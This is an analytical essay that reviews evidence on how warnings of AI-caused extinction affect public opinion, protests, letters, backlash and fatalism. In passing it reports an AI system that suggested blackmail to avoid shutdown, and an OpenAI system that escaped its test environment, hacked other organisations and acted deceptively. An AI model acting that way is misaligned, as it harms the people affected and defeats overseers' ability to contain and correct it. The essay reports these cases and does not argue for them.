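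In most demographic groups, existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues studied, and it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. They therefore overstate their results when they write in the abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

Three psychological barriers have been proposed to explain why extinction messages scored poorly in the message test. The first is that people avoid thinking about death, as terror management theory predicts. The second is that people pay more attention to information that relates to their own lives, and they lack personal reference points for extinction. The third is that people misjudge exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every four months is 512 times as large after three years, but someone who expects the first four months' increase to keep repeating would guess ten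 times. People who think this way may find warnings about rapid AI progress absurd. The test did not measure any of these barriers, so it cannot show which, if any, lowered the scores.

### From a ranking to a campaign strategy

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public, and that campaigners should start with jobs and children. The ranking supports some steps of their reasoning better than others.

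The ranking measures relative appeal. Respondents pick one "most" and one "least" on each screen, so the scores of the 18 messages average zero, and some are negative, however good or bad the messages are. The method also doesn't compare respondents' views before and after they read the messages, so the jobs messages may have ranked highest without changing anyone's mind.

Asking people to rank dangers may also exaggerate how much those dangers compete for their concern. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns about AI and found that a single factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers. People who worried a lot about one danger tended to worry about the others. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Campaigners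 who lead with extinction and those who lead with jobs may therefore be recruiting many of the same people.

*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people misjudge what would motivate them. It reports a randomised field trial, run with the British branch of the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. When asked, people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them, Shreedhar explains in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026). In the field, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. This undermines Trippenbach and colleagues' method more than their advice, because pictures of floods on people's own doorsteps also did well in the trial, and a flooded street is much more like a lost job than like the end of humanity.

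The messages were also very short. One of the mental health messages read: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so low that without it, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero. With 3,543 showings, the score of any one message has a margin of error of only a few hundredths. The uncertainty comes mostly from having only three messages per theme. Three different sentences about extinction might have ranked higher or lower, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a small number of the possible messages.

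Yudkowsky and Soares's argument cannot fit in sentences of that length. Wilson had people read an explanation of superintelligence that took about three minutes. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The study was a small pilot, and participants may have told Wilson what he seemed to want to hear. He measured concern and support but not action, so participants may have become more worried without becoming more likely to act.

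A larger British trial gives better support to Trippenbach and colleagues. In March 2026 Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives the results as scores on an index:

| Harm | Score |
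|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Loss of jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction therefore came last in two countries under two different methods, even when people had time to read about it. That makes it unlikely that the American result was due to three badly written messages. The index appears to give the strongest harm a score of 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. The score alone is also not enough to tell whether reading about extinction had more effect than reading nothing. The founder is also using the trial to argue for a campaign strategy, so Social Change Lab's own report would be a better guide to the trial's limits.

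Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. Both results could be right, because the environment was not among the American themes. But participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups seldom saw losing work to AI as a political matter, which is another reason to doubt the jobs theme. According to the founder's post, people in the British trial were readier to act on harms that were happening now or that threatened others they felt responsible for, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People may be sad or anxious about losing a job without being angry at anyone they could vote out.

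Even if campaigns on jobs and children did mobilise people, they might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against greater dangers. The founder's post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The Act, which imposes a broad set of duties on internet platforms, followed campaigning over the death of one teenager, Molly Russell. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that legislators could instead stop at something like age limits for chatbots. Even the broader rules would be inadequate for anyone who accepts the extinction-by-default narrative, because tests and audits leave companies free to build superintelligence.

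Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in this finding, because it supports Seismic's existing strategy of campaigning on everyday harms. That is a reason for others to repeat the test, but not a reason to suspect the data, because the team wants to prevent catastrophe too and would gain nothing by steering extinction campaigners towards a weaker message.

They base their broader claim, that extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public, on Google searches for "AI extinction" up to September 2025, the month *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and hardly moved during the British government's AI safety summit that November. A smaller rise in August 2025 coincided with a much larger one in searches about AI and suicide, after news of the death of a 16-year-old in California. The claim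 was reasonable at the time, but much has happened since. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), an account of the Hugging Face break-in made catastrophe seem plausible to focus groups that summer.

### People who name AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory has the longest record of whether people think of extinction by AI unprompted. It asks about 300 American adults on Prolific to name three possible causes of human extinction within a century, the same open question it used in its 2023 study. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" does not count.

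| Survey | Share listing AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

With 300 respondents, the last two figures each have a margin of error of about five points, so the latest rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The share grew by five points in the first four months, when ChatGPT was new, by only three in the following year, and most recently by ten in less than a year. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively compares the latest rise with the period after ChatGPT's launch, and suggests two causes, faster AI progress and the summer's incidents with rogue agents, which the media covered heavily. The Observatory does not credit campaigners, though it campaigns to raise awareness itself.

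The trend is more reliable than the 34 percent figure, which the Observatory does not think means much by itself. People who do paid surveys online may well know more about AI than the average American, and the Observatory admits that some participants do not take the questions seriously. But if the mix of people on Prolific has stayed about the same, the increase is probably real.

"Awareness" is also a loose name for what the question measures. Someone who has read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and thinks it is nonsense would leave AI off the list and count as unaware. A person who lists AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, counts as aware even if she thinks the danger is tiny. Because the question mentions extinction, the answers don't show how often people think about the subject unprompted, or whether they would vote on it. After the December 2025 survey, Otto thought majority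 support was still unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, unlike regulation aimed at problems such as job losses.

Even so, the series complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' account, because awareness rose from 15 to 24 percent between April 2024 and December 2025, a period in which they saw no lasting mobilisation. Both findings can be true, since many more people can learn of a danger without more people acting on it.

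### Letters and petitions

ControlAI claims on its website to have helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban on developing superintelligence. This is the clearest sign of people acting in support of a remedy like the one the warnings propose. But an American who writes to one representative and two senators sends three messages, and if everyone did this, the total would represent about 65,000 people. The lowest estimate is that 8 percent of American adults, about 21 million people, contact Congress each year. Even if each message came from a different American, the senders would equal less than 1 percent of that number.

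Online tools make it easy to send messages to officials about AI. On the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, a visitor enters an address and picks the issues that matter most to them, and the website drafts and sends a message. But Neblo (2025), a political scientist, told a committee of the House of Representatives that easy-to-use digital channels can make messages seem less authentic or important to congressional staff.

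The only estimate of what ControlAI's emails achieve is modest. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits those emails with about five to ten of the parliamentarians' signatures on the group's statement. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, though no one can know which signatories would have signed anyway. Controlled evidence from other issues is more encouraging. *Talking to Congress* cites a Michigan study in which constituents contacted randomly chosen state legislators, which raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by 12 percent. State legislators probably hear from fewer people than members of Congress do, so each message may have more effect.

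Signing a petition takes even less effort, and by the end of Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real one for AI regulation. They had just read about the harms of AI and had the petition in front of them, so this is close to the highest rate anyone could expect. The figure covers all participants, whichever harm they had read about, and the petition asked for regulation rather than a halt.

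Local campaigns against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have got much further. One petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project, according to the founder's post, which contrasts this with about 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching through London, but it illustrates the importance of response efficacy. Residents could see what was threatening their water and electricity bills, and a local authority could remove the threat by refusing permission, whereas no local authority could do the same about superintelligence.

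### Marches

Protests take more commitment than letters, and the turnout has been small:

| Date and place | Turnout | What the protesters wanted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, London | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly |
| March 2026, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Each company to pause if the others do |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | About 400, or just over 200 | Each company to pause if the others do |
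| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | About two dozen | To express disapproval of AI |
| After July 2026, London | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |

The higher July figure comes from Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), and the lower one from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had called the March event the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Even the higher July figure is 1/250 of the 100,000 people MIRI wants for its march on Washington.

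The September rally described in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) is a poor test of whether the summer's break-ins created a mass movement. Such a movement should have made the rally larger than earlier ones, but it took place on a Thursday morning outside a business conference, when many sympathisers would have been at work.

Not all the marchers came because of extinction. In July they also complained about rising rents, job cuts and environmental damage. The later of the two London marches was more about extinction. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three participants, aged 24, 33 and 60, who all spoke of human extinction, and one of them wanted an immediate halt to training the largest systems until people can do it safely. The warning can bring some people onto the street, but they may be an unusual few who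 heard it because they already followed AI closely.

Donations are an even poorer measure of how many people support the movement, because over the past decade wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that researchers track campaign groups' donation and membership figures over time, which would be more informative than Google searches.

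### Paying video creators

Campaigners have begun spending money to reach people who would not otherwise look for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60 percent of their output to deal with AI's effects on society.

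Some of these videos explain how quickly AI is improving, or describe an experiment in which a system misbehaved, without forecasting human extinction. The fellowship's condition also covered topics such as workplace automation. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, says he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His audience may trust him more because he is not a campaigner, but they may come away with a much weaker view than ControlAI's.

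Competition for viewers favours the most alarming version of a warning. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an AI system suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research, after which it reached 10 million views. He did not show the two titles to randomly chosen groups, so other things may have helped. Still, his experience fits the Facebook trial better than the message test, and people who say that extinction would not motivate them may still click on a video about it.

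Clicking on a video takes much less commitment than writing a letter, though. A view can last a few seconds, and a paid placement reaches people who came for something else. ControlAI could learn more by giving each sponsored video its own link to the letter-writing page and counting how many viewers send a message. If the group also sponsored similar videos about jobs or children, with the same request at the end, it could compare how many viewers acted on each subject instead of relying on what they said would move them.

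## Dismissal and backlash

Someone who hears that AI will kill everyone and does nothing may believe the claim but see no use in writing to their representative. People who reject the claim react in four main ways. Some find it implausible, some distrust the person making it whatever the argument, some resent being pushed (which psychologists call reactance), and some organise against the campaign through lobbying, advertising or elections.

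Listeners who dismiss the warnings, because they find them implausible or distrust the source, keep about the same views as before. Backlash, which includes reactance and organised opposition, can leave campaigners worse off than if they had said nothing. If ten of a hundred listeners come to favour a halt and the rest don't change their minds, the campaign gains ten supporters. If fifteen of the others were already sympathetic and turn against a halt, the campaign instead loses five supporters overall. Pollsters who record only agreement and disagreement cannot tell these reactions apart, so it helps to let people explain their answers.

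### Objections to a one-sentence warning

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. About 31 percent (342 people) disagreed. The resulting report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts their written answers by theme, with some answers counted under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
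|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those who put other problems first objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Among people below the median age of 30, 43 percent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people.

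These people may have rejected only the ranking and may still want the government to restrain AI. Rethink Priorities says the comparison could provoke backlash, but that its data do not show this.

Outright disbelief was less common. About 80 people, or 7 percent of everyone surveyed, wrote that AI would not cause extinction. Disbelief that AI will almost certainly cause extinction is probably much more widespread, because the statement only presents extinction as a risk. Some who agreed with it would surely have rejected a claim of near-certainty, but Rethink Priorities did not analyse their answers. The sample was also not weighted to resemble the population.

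The people who said "not yet" often wrote as if the weakness of current systems settled the matter. One reasoned that AI could not be close to dangerous because Siri still couldn't take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparation has to start early, which campaigners can do without claiming that superintelligence is near. Some of these objections may be weaker now. In 2023, before the Hugging Face break-in, it was easier to believe that an AI system does only what its programmers tell it to do.

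None of the themes involves distrust of the statement's signatories or anger at being pressured. People had little reason for either, because the statement includes no speaker's name and no specific demand on the reader. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing and may have thought of one only when asked.

### Company heads and a real break-in

Just after the Hugging Face break-in, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show researchers which passages they liked.

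The July script told participants to worry about catastrophe because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to participants.

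The break-in may not fully explain the script's success, because Engagious changed other parts too. In the August version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants who used AI didn't recognise in themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The evidence comes from focus groups, which are small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, their scores or who paid for the work. The firm was trying to find a script that would win support for regulation, so it was not a neutral judge of its own success.

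The July script may also have failed with conservatives because they distrusted the three executives, or because they considered anybody's opinion weak evidence for such an extraordinary claim. To tell which, a researcher would have to attribute the same warning to different speakers. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* comes close. It reports a poll that asked voters whether they agreed with statements by Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo. But each statement was different, so the answers reflect the words as much as the speaker.

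Participants in July supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want only those measures may not need to mention extinction, but none of the six was a halt. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. MIRI shares their objection to acting alone, since it thinks a halt in one country would fail.

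### When dire messages lower belief

A frightening message could also weaken people's belief in the danger it describes. The best-known evidence for this concerns climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief in a just world, where everyone broadly gets what they deserve. A disaster that will strike innocent people contradicts this belief, and people can resolve the conflict by deciding that the disaster is not coming.

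The first experiment involved 97 students (Blackman, 2011, *From Freakanomics*). The students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", then read a news article about global warming. All the articles opened with the same facts from the United Nations' climate panel, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*).

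Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. The summary Blackman quotes mentions increased scepticism only among strong believers in a just world. The difference matters to campaigners because a warning that puts off one type of reader is a much smaller problem than one that puts off readers in general. In both accounts, the hopeful ending reduced scepticism.

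For their second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people from 30 American cities through Craigslist. Half unscrambled sentences about the world being just, and the other half unscrambled sentences about injustice. Everyone then watched a warning about global warming. Those primed to think of the world as just were more sceptical of global warming and less willing to change how they lived than the other group.

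Feinberg and Willer's samples were very small. With about 48 people in each half of the first experiment, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, twice the average effect of a fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review. In the second experiment, the difference had to be more than 0.8 standard deviations. Experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Other psychologists have also struggled to reproduce some of the best-known results from scrambled-sentence priming.

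The larger reviews by Tannenbaum and colleagues and by Bigsby and Albarracín found no general tendency for messages about the environment and society to backfire. But neither review reported separate results for people who believe strongly in a just world, so Feinberg and Willer could still be right that the messages backfire with this minority, whose reaction would not show in the average.

The theory would apply to AI extinction too, since extinction would kill people regardless of what they deserve. But in the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 test, Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown raised readers' estimates of the risk. Many Americans already saw climate change as a partisan issue in 2011, while few saw AI that way in 2023. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans keeps widening, warnings about AI may start to meet the same resistance.

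### Resentment at being pushed

Reactance is a response to pressure, whether the news that comes with it is good or bad. The American psychologist Jack Brehm, who described it in 1966, held that people who feel that someone is taking away a choice want it back, and may assert it by doing the opposite of what they are told.

In *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), James Dillard and Lijiang Shen studied how people react to forceful messages about flossing and drinking. Forceful wording, which left readers no room to disagree, made them feel that the message threatened their freedom. Readers who felt this way tended to respond with anger and counterarguments, which made the message less persuasive.

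Warnings of near-certain extinction from AI may cause less resentment than leaflets urging people to drink less, because they don't require most people to give up anything today. But they leave little room for disagreement, since people who prefer a slowdown or better safety tests hear that these would also end in everyone's death. Reactance, or resistance to a perceived loss of freedom, should be strongest among software developers and others who depend on better AI models, because they would lose something concrete under a halt.

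There is little direct evidence of reactance to warnings about AI. One person who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement disliked its "fearful/pessimistic approach". Conservatives in the Engagious groups disliked "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures. This looks like reactance, although Engagious attributes it to mistrust of bureaucracy. Some of the people who lowered their estimate of the risk after reading one of AI Impacts' arguments may have been pushing back, but others probably gave a slightly different answer the second time, as people often do.

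### The cost of claiming certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares claim near-certainty about a question on which experts disagree widely, so listeners who know of the disagreement have to decide whether the two men are overconfident or understand something other experts have missed. None of the self-described experts at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimates of the risk. In Roniger's experiment, readers found the fearful article less credible than the other articles, even though it presented catastrophe only as a possibility.

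Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied how confidence affects the credibility of court testimony in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). People generally find confident witnesses more believable than hesitant ones at first. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about something, the error damaged their credibility more if they had been sure of it. After a mistake, a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one.

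*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, reports three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Some received only a forecast of the lowest temperature, while others also learned how uncertain it was. Those who knew the uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who received only the temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and information about uncertainty reduced this reluctance.

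Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little damage to trust. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that trust in a figure and its source fell only slightly when the figure came with a statement of uncertainty, and mostly when the statement was in words instead of numbers (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020). The experiments used facts such as migration statistics, which arouse less feeling than extinction does. A campaigner who called extinction probable instead of certain might keep people's trust but alarm them less.

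A simple calculation illustrates why a confident forecast that fails is so costly. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster equally likely to be reliable, meaning that events happen as often as he says they will, or useless, meaning that he is right half the time. The forecaster gives a 95 percent chance that something will happen by a certain date, and it doesn't happen. The listener should now believe that he is reliable with a probability of

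0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent.

If the forecaster had said 60 percent, the figure would be 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 percent. A confident forecaster gains more from being right (66 percent against 55), but not nearly enough to make up for what he loses by being wrong.

The extinction-by-default narrative avoids part of this danger because it gives no date and applies only if someone builds superintelligence. If nobody has built it by 2040, that will not prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. But a sceptic can complain that their claim cannot be tested until a superintelligence either kills everyone or spares them.

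Audiences may not remember the conditions attached to a warning. One person who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that "here we are 39 years later". *AI 2027* is more exposed to this kind of dismissal because its title includes a year. It did not predict that everyone would die on a fixed schedule, but if AI companies in 2028 still look much as they do now, opponents will probably treat it as a failed prophecy, and may hold this against MIRI as well.

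### Organised opposition

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study that found the extinction message had largely failed, and he credits his own side with having "beat it back". He expects campaigners to move on to messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

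He thinks the result will be bad laws, and he compares it to what happened with nuclear power. He says oil companies spent years spreading fear that held back nuclear plants, and that air pollution from other energy sources then killed millions of people. But campaigning was not the only cause of the fear in either case. Accidents such as Chernobyl also frightened people, as the Hugging Face break-in frightened the Engagious groups.

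Ng's complaint fits some campaigners better than others. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended leading with jobs and children, although they also want to prevent catastrophe. They hope the resulting rules would help with all three problems, but someone who joined the campaign to protect children might still feel misled on learning of its other aim.

MIRI is much less open to the charge because, although it wants to measure which of its arguments work, its conclusion doesn't depend on the results. Ng says he judges campaigners partly by whether their position is consistent, and MIRI passes that test even though he considers its message a failure. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between a theme that polls well and a reputation for saying what they think.

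Ng also accuses AI companies of using talk of danger for their own ends, such as advertising how powerful their technology is or bringing in rules that block competing open-source projects. The charge became more relevant in September 2026, when industry leaders called for a slower pace of AI development. Debate over whether the doomsday scenarios were plausible then intensified, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026).

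The criticism that extinction warnings are marketing makes sense when an executive issues them and keeps building AI. But it makes little sense when they come from MIRI, whose draft treaty would stop every company from training its most powerful systems, or from protesters who march on the companies' offices. Still, some of the respondents in Politico's poll who saw AI leaders' warnings as marketing may think the same of anyone who repeats them.

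People have been sceptical of optimistic messages about AI too. The Engagious groups also heard a script in favour of rapid progress, and did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Only 38 percent of voters agreed with Altman's statement about faster scientific progress, the most popular of the positive statements that the Institute for Family Studies tested.

The opposition has far more money than the campaigners, although little of it is aimed at the extinction claim itself. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, gets most of its money from OpenAI's president and from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the two largest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40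 congressional candidates (CNBC, *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*). Not all of this money is opposition, because rival AI companies fund groups on opposite sides.

The AI industry's political spending does not show that extinction warnings provoked a backlash, because the dispute is mainly over regulation and the industry would probably have fought strict rules even without them. The spending can also backfire. Michigan Public reports that a flood of advertisements and texts about Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law, seems mainly to have made him better known.

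Supporters of regulation have started to organise too. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted tighter rules. In November 2026 it announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). The project is close to what Ng objects to, although parties test their messages on every issue. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, many Republicans may reject it for that reason alone.

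### An attack on Altman's home

Violence by someone who believes the claim could also turn people against those who make it. In the early hours of 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a lit Molotov cocktail at a house Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

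According to the *Criminal Complaint*, sworn by an FBI agent (Villalobos, 2026), the man accused of trying to kill Sam Altman was carrying a document with a section titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". He had talked about extinction before. In *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, Mills (2026) describes interviewing him in January, after finding posts on an online forum called Stop AI that suggested he thought it was time for violence.

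He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and a complaint contains only allegations, as the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) notes. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The record links the attack to a fear of extinction, but does not show how much that fear contributed compared with illness, or whether any campaigner's message influenced him. A shooting outside the house two days later should not count as a second case, because the police report that Thubron describes in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* gives no motive.

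The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, blamed the attack on irresponsible criticism of AI. PauseAI replied that the accused had posted on its public forum but had never been a member, and that it exists to give people a peaceful and democratic way to act. Some technical staff in the industry objected to Lehane's argument, and one said it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers". Altman himself wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

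The attack had no obvious effect on public opinion about AI. A larger share of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly in YouGov's poll at the end of May than in Pew's in February, two months before the attack. The pollsters used different methods, so the rise may not be real, but a sharp turn against the campaigners' cause would probably have shown up. Neither poll asked what people thought of the campaigners, so their reputation could still have suffered.

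## Fatalism: whether people told of near-certain doom give up

People can believe a warning about AI and still do nothing because they think nothing would help. This is fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Pollsters can easily miss it, because a fatalist may say that extinction is likely, and even agree that governments should prevent it, but see no reason to write to a politician or join a march. Merry and Mattingly, in *Framing the climate crisis*, describe climate fatalism as a change in how people define the problem, from solvable to unsolvable.

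Fatalism is the belief that an outcome is unavoidable, while despair is a feeling, and people can have one without the other. A fatalist may be cheerful, and someone in despair may think a treaty could work but lack the energy to campaign for it. Pessimists expect the worst but don't think it is unavoidable, so they can still act. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimists in this sense, since they expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it, yet ask governments to stop anyone from building it.

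Some people think that AI is inevitable, but they need not expect it to cause extinction. An investor who is sure that nobody can stop superintelligence may look forward to it. The belief leads to fatalism only when someone combines it with the extinction-by-default narrative. That person reasons that someone is bound to build superintelligence and that everyone will die when they do. If the book persuades a listener who already assumes that nobody can stop the technology, she has a reason to give up instead of a reason to act.

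### Does near-certainty make action pointless?

The worry that warnings of near-certain extinction make people fatalistic rests on two premises. The first is that the warnings make extinction seem almost certain, and the second is that people see less point in trying to prevent something that seems almost certain. If both are true, people who hear these warnings will do less to prevent extinction than they would have done after a milder warning.

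The second premise is doubtful, because the benefit of acting depends on how much the action lowers the risk and not on how high the risk was to begin with:

benefit of acting = harm × (risk if nobody acts − risk if people act)

Suppose a campaign lowers the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 60 to 55 percent. A listener who accepts the narrative might think superintelligence would be 95 percent likely to cause extinction, so for her the campaign lowers the overall risk from 57 to about 52 percent. For a listener who thinks extinction would be 10 percent likely, it lowers the risk from 6 to 5.5 percent. The first listener therefore has more than nine times as much reason to join.

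People do not always judge risks this way. The risk falls by about a twelfth in both cases, so someone who thinks in proportions would find the campaign equally worthwhile in each. Someone else may feel that a 52 percent chance of extinction is still hopeless.

The calculation also depends on listeners remembering that the near-certainty is conditional. The condition is in the title of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but someone repeating the argument to a friend may shorten it to "AI is going to kill us all". A person who remembers only the short version will put the risk at 95 percent whether or not governments act, and will see no benefit in acting. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. They may have meant that this would happen whatever governments do, or unless governments do something.

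Many people hold a conditional belief of this kind about climate change. *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues that about 60 percent of people in high-income countries, and about 40 percent in middle-income countries, thought climate change would probably cause human extinction if nobody did anything to limit it. Climate policies are nevertheless popular in most countries, so a majority can expect extinction by default and still want governments to act. Climate change is also the subject on which researchers have most studied whether gloomy warnings make people give up.

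### Pessimists who act

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) is often cited for the view that frightening climate messages discourage people. It reports two studies, one on pictures of climate change and one on icons, meaning single things that stand for the whole problem. It concludes that images of catastrophe can attract attention and concern but do not make people feel personally engaged, and may lead to denial. People who deny a danger, though, are not fatalistic about it. Feinberg and Willer's experiments with apocalyptic articles also dealt mainly with disbelief.

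Two American surveys from 2013 come closer to measuring fatalism. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) uses them to argue that some pessimists are highly motivated. In the first, researchers asked 674 people who believed in global warming to say in their own words what made them hopeful or doubtful that it could be reduced. The most common answer about hope was that they had none (17 percent). But only 6 percent of those who gave a reason for doubt said it was too late. Far more said that other people did not care enough (25 percent) or were greedy (18 percent).

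In the second survey, the researchers turned these answers into statements and asked 1,310 people how much they agreed with them. They also asked whether people supported six climate policies, and whether they would do things such as sign a petition or write to an official if someone they respected asked them to. The answers fell into four groups:

| Attitude | Example | Link with policy support | Link with willingness to act politically |
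|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "Humanity will rise to the occasion" | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late, or humans can't fight Mother Nature | −0.25 | −0.29 |

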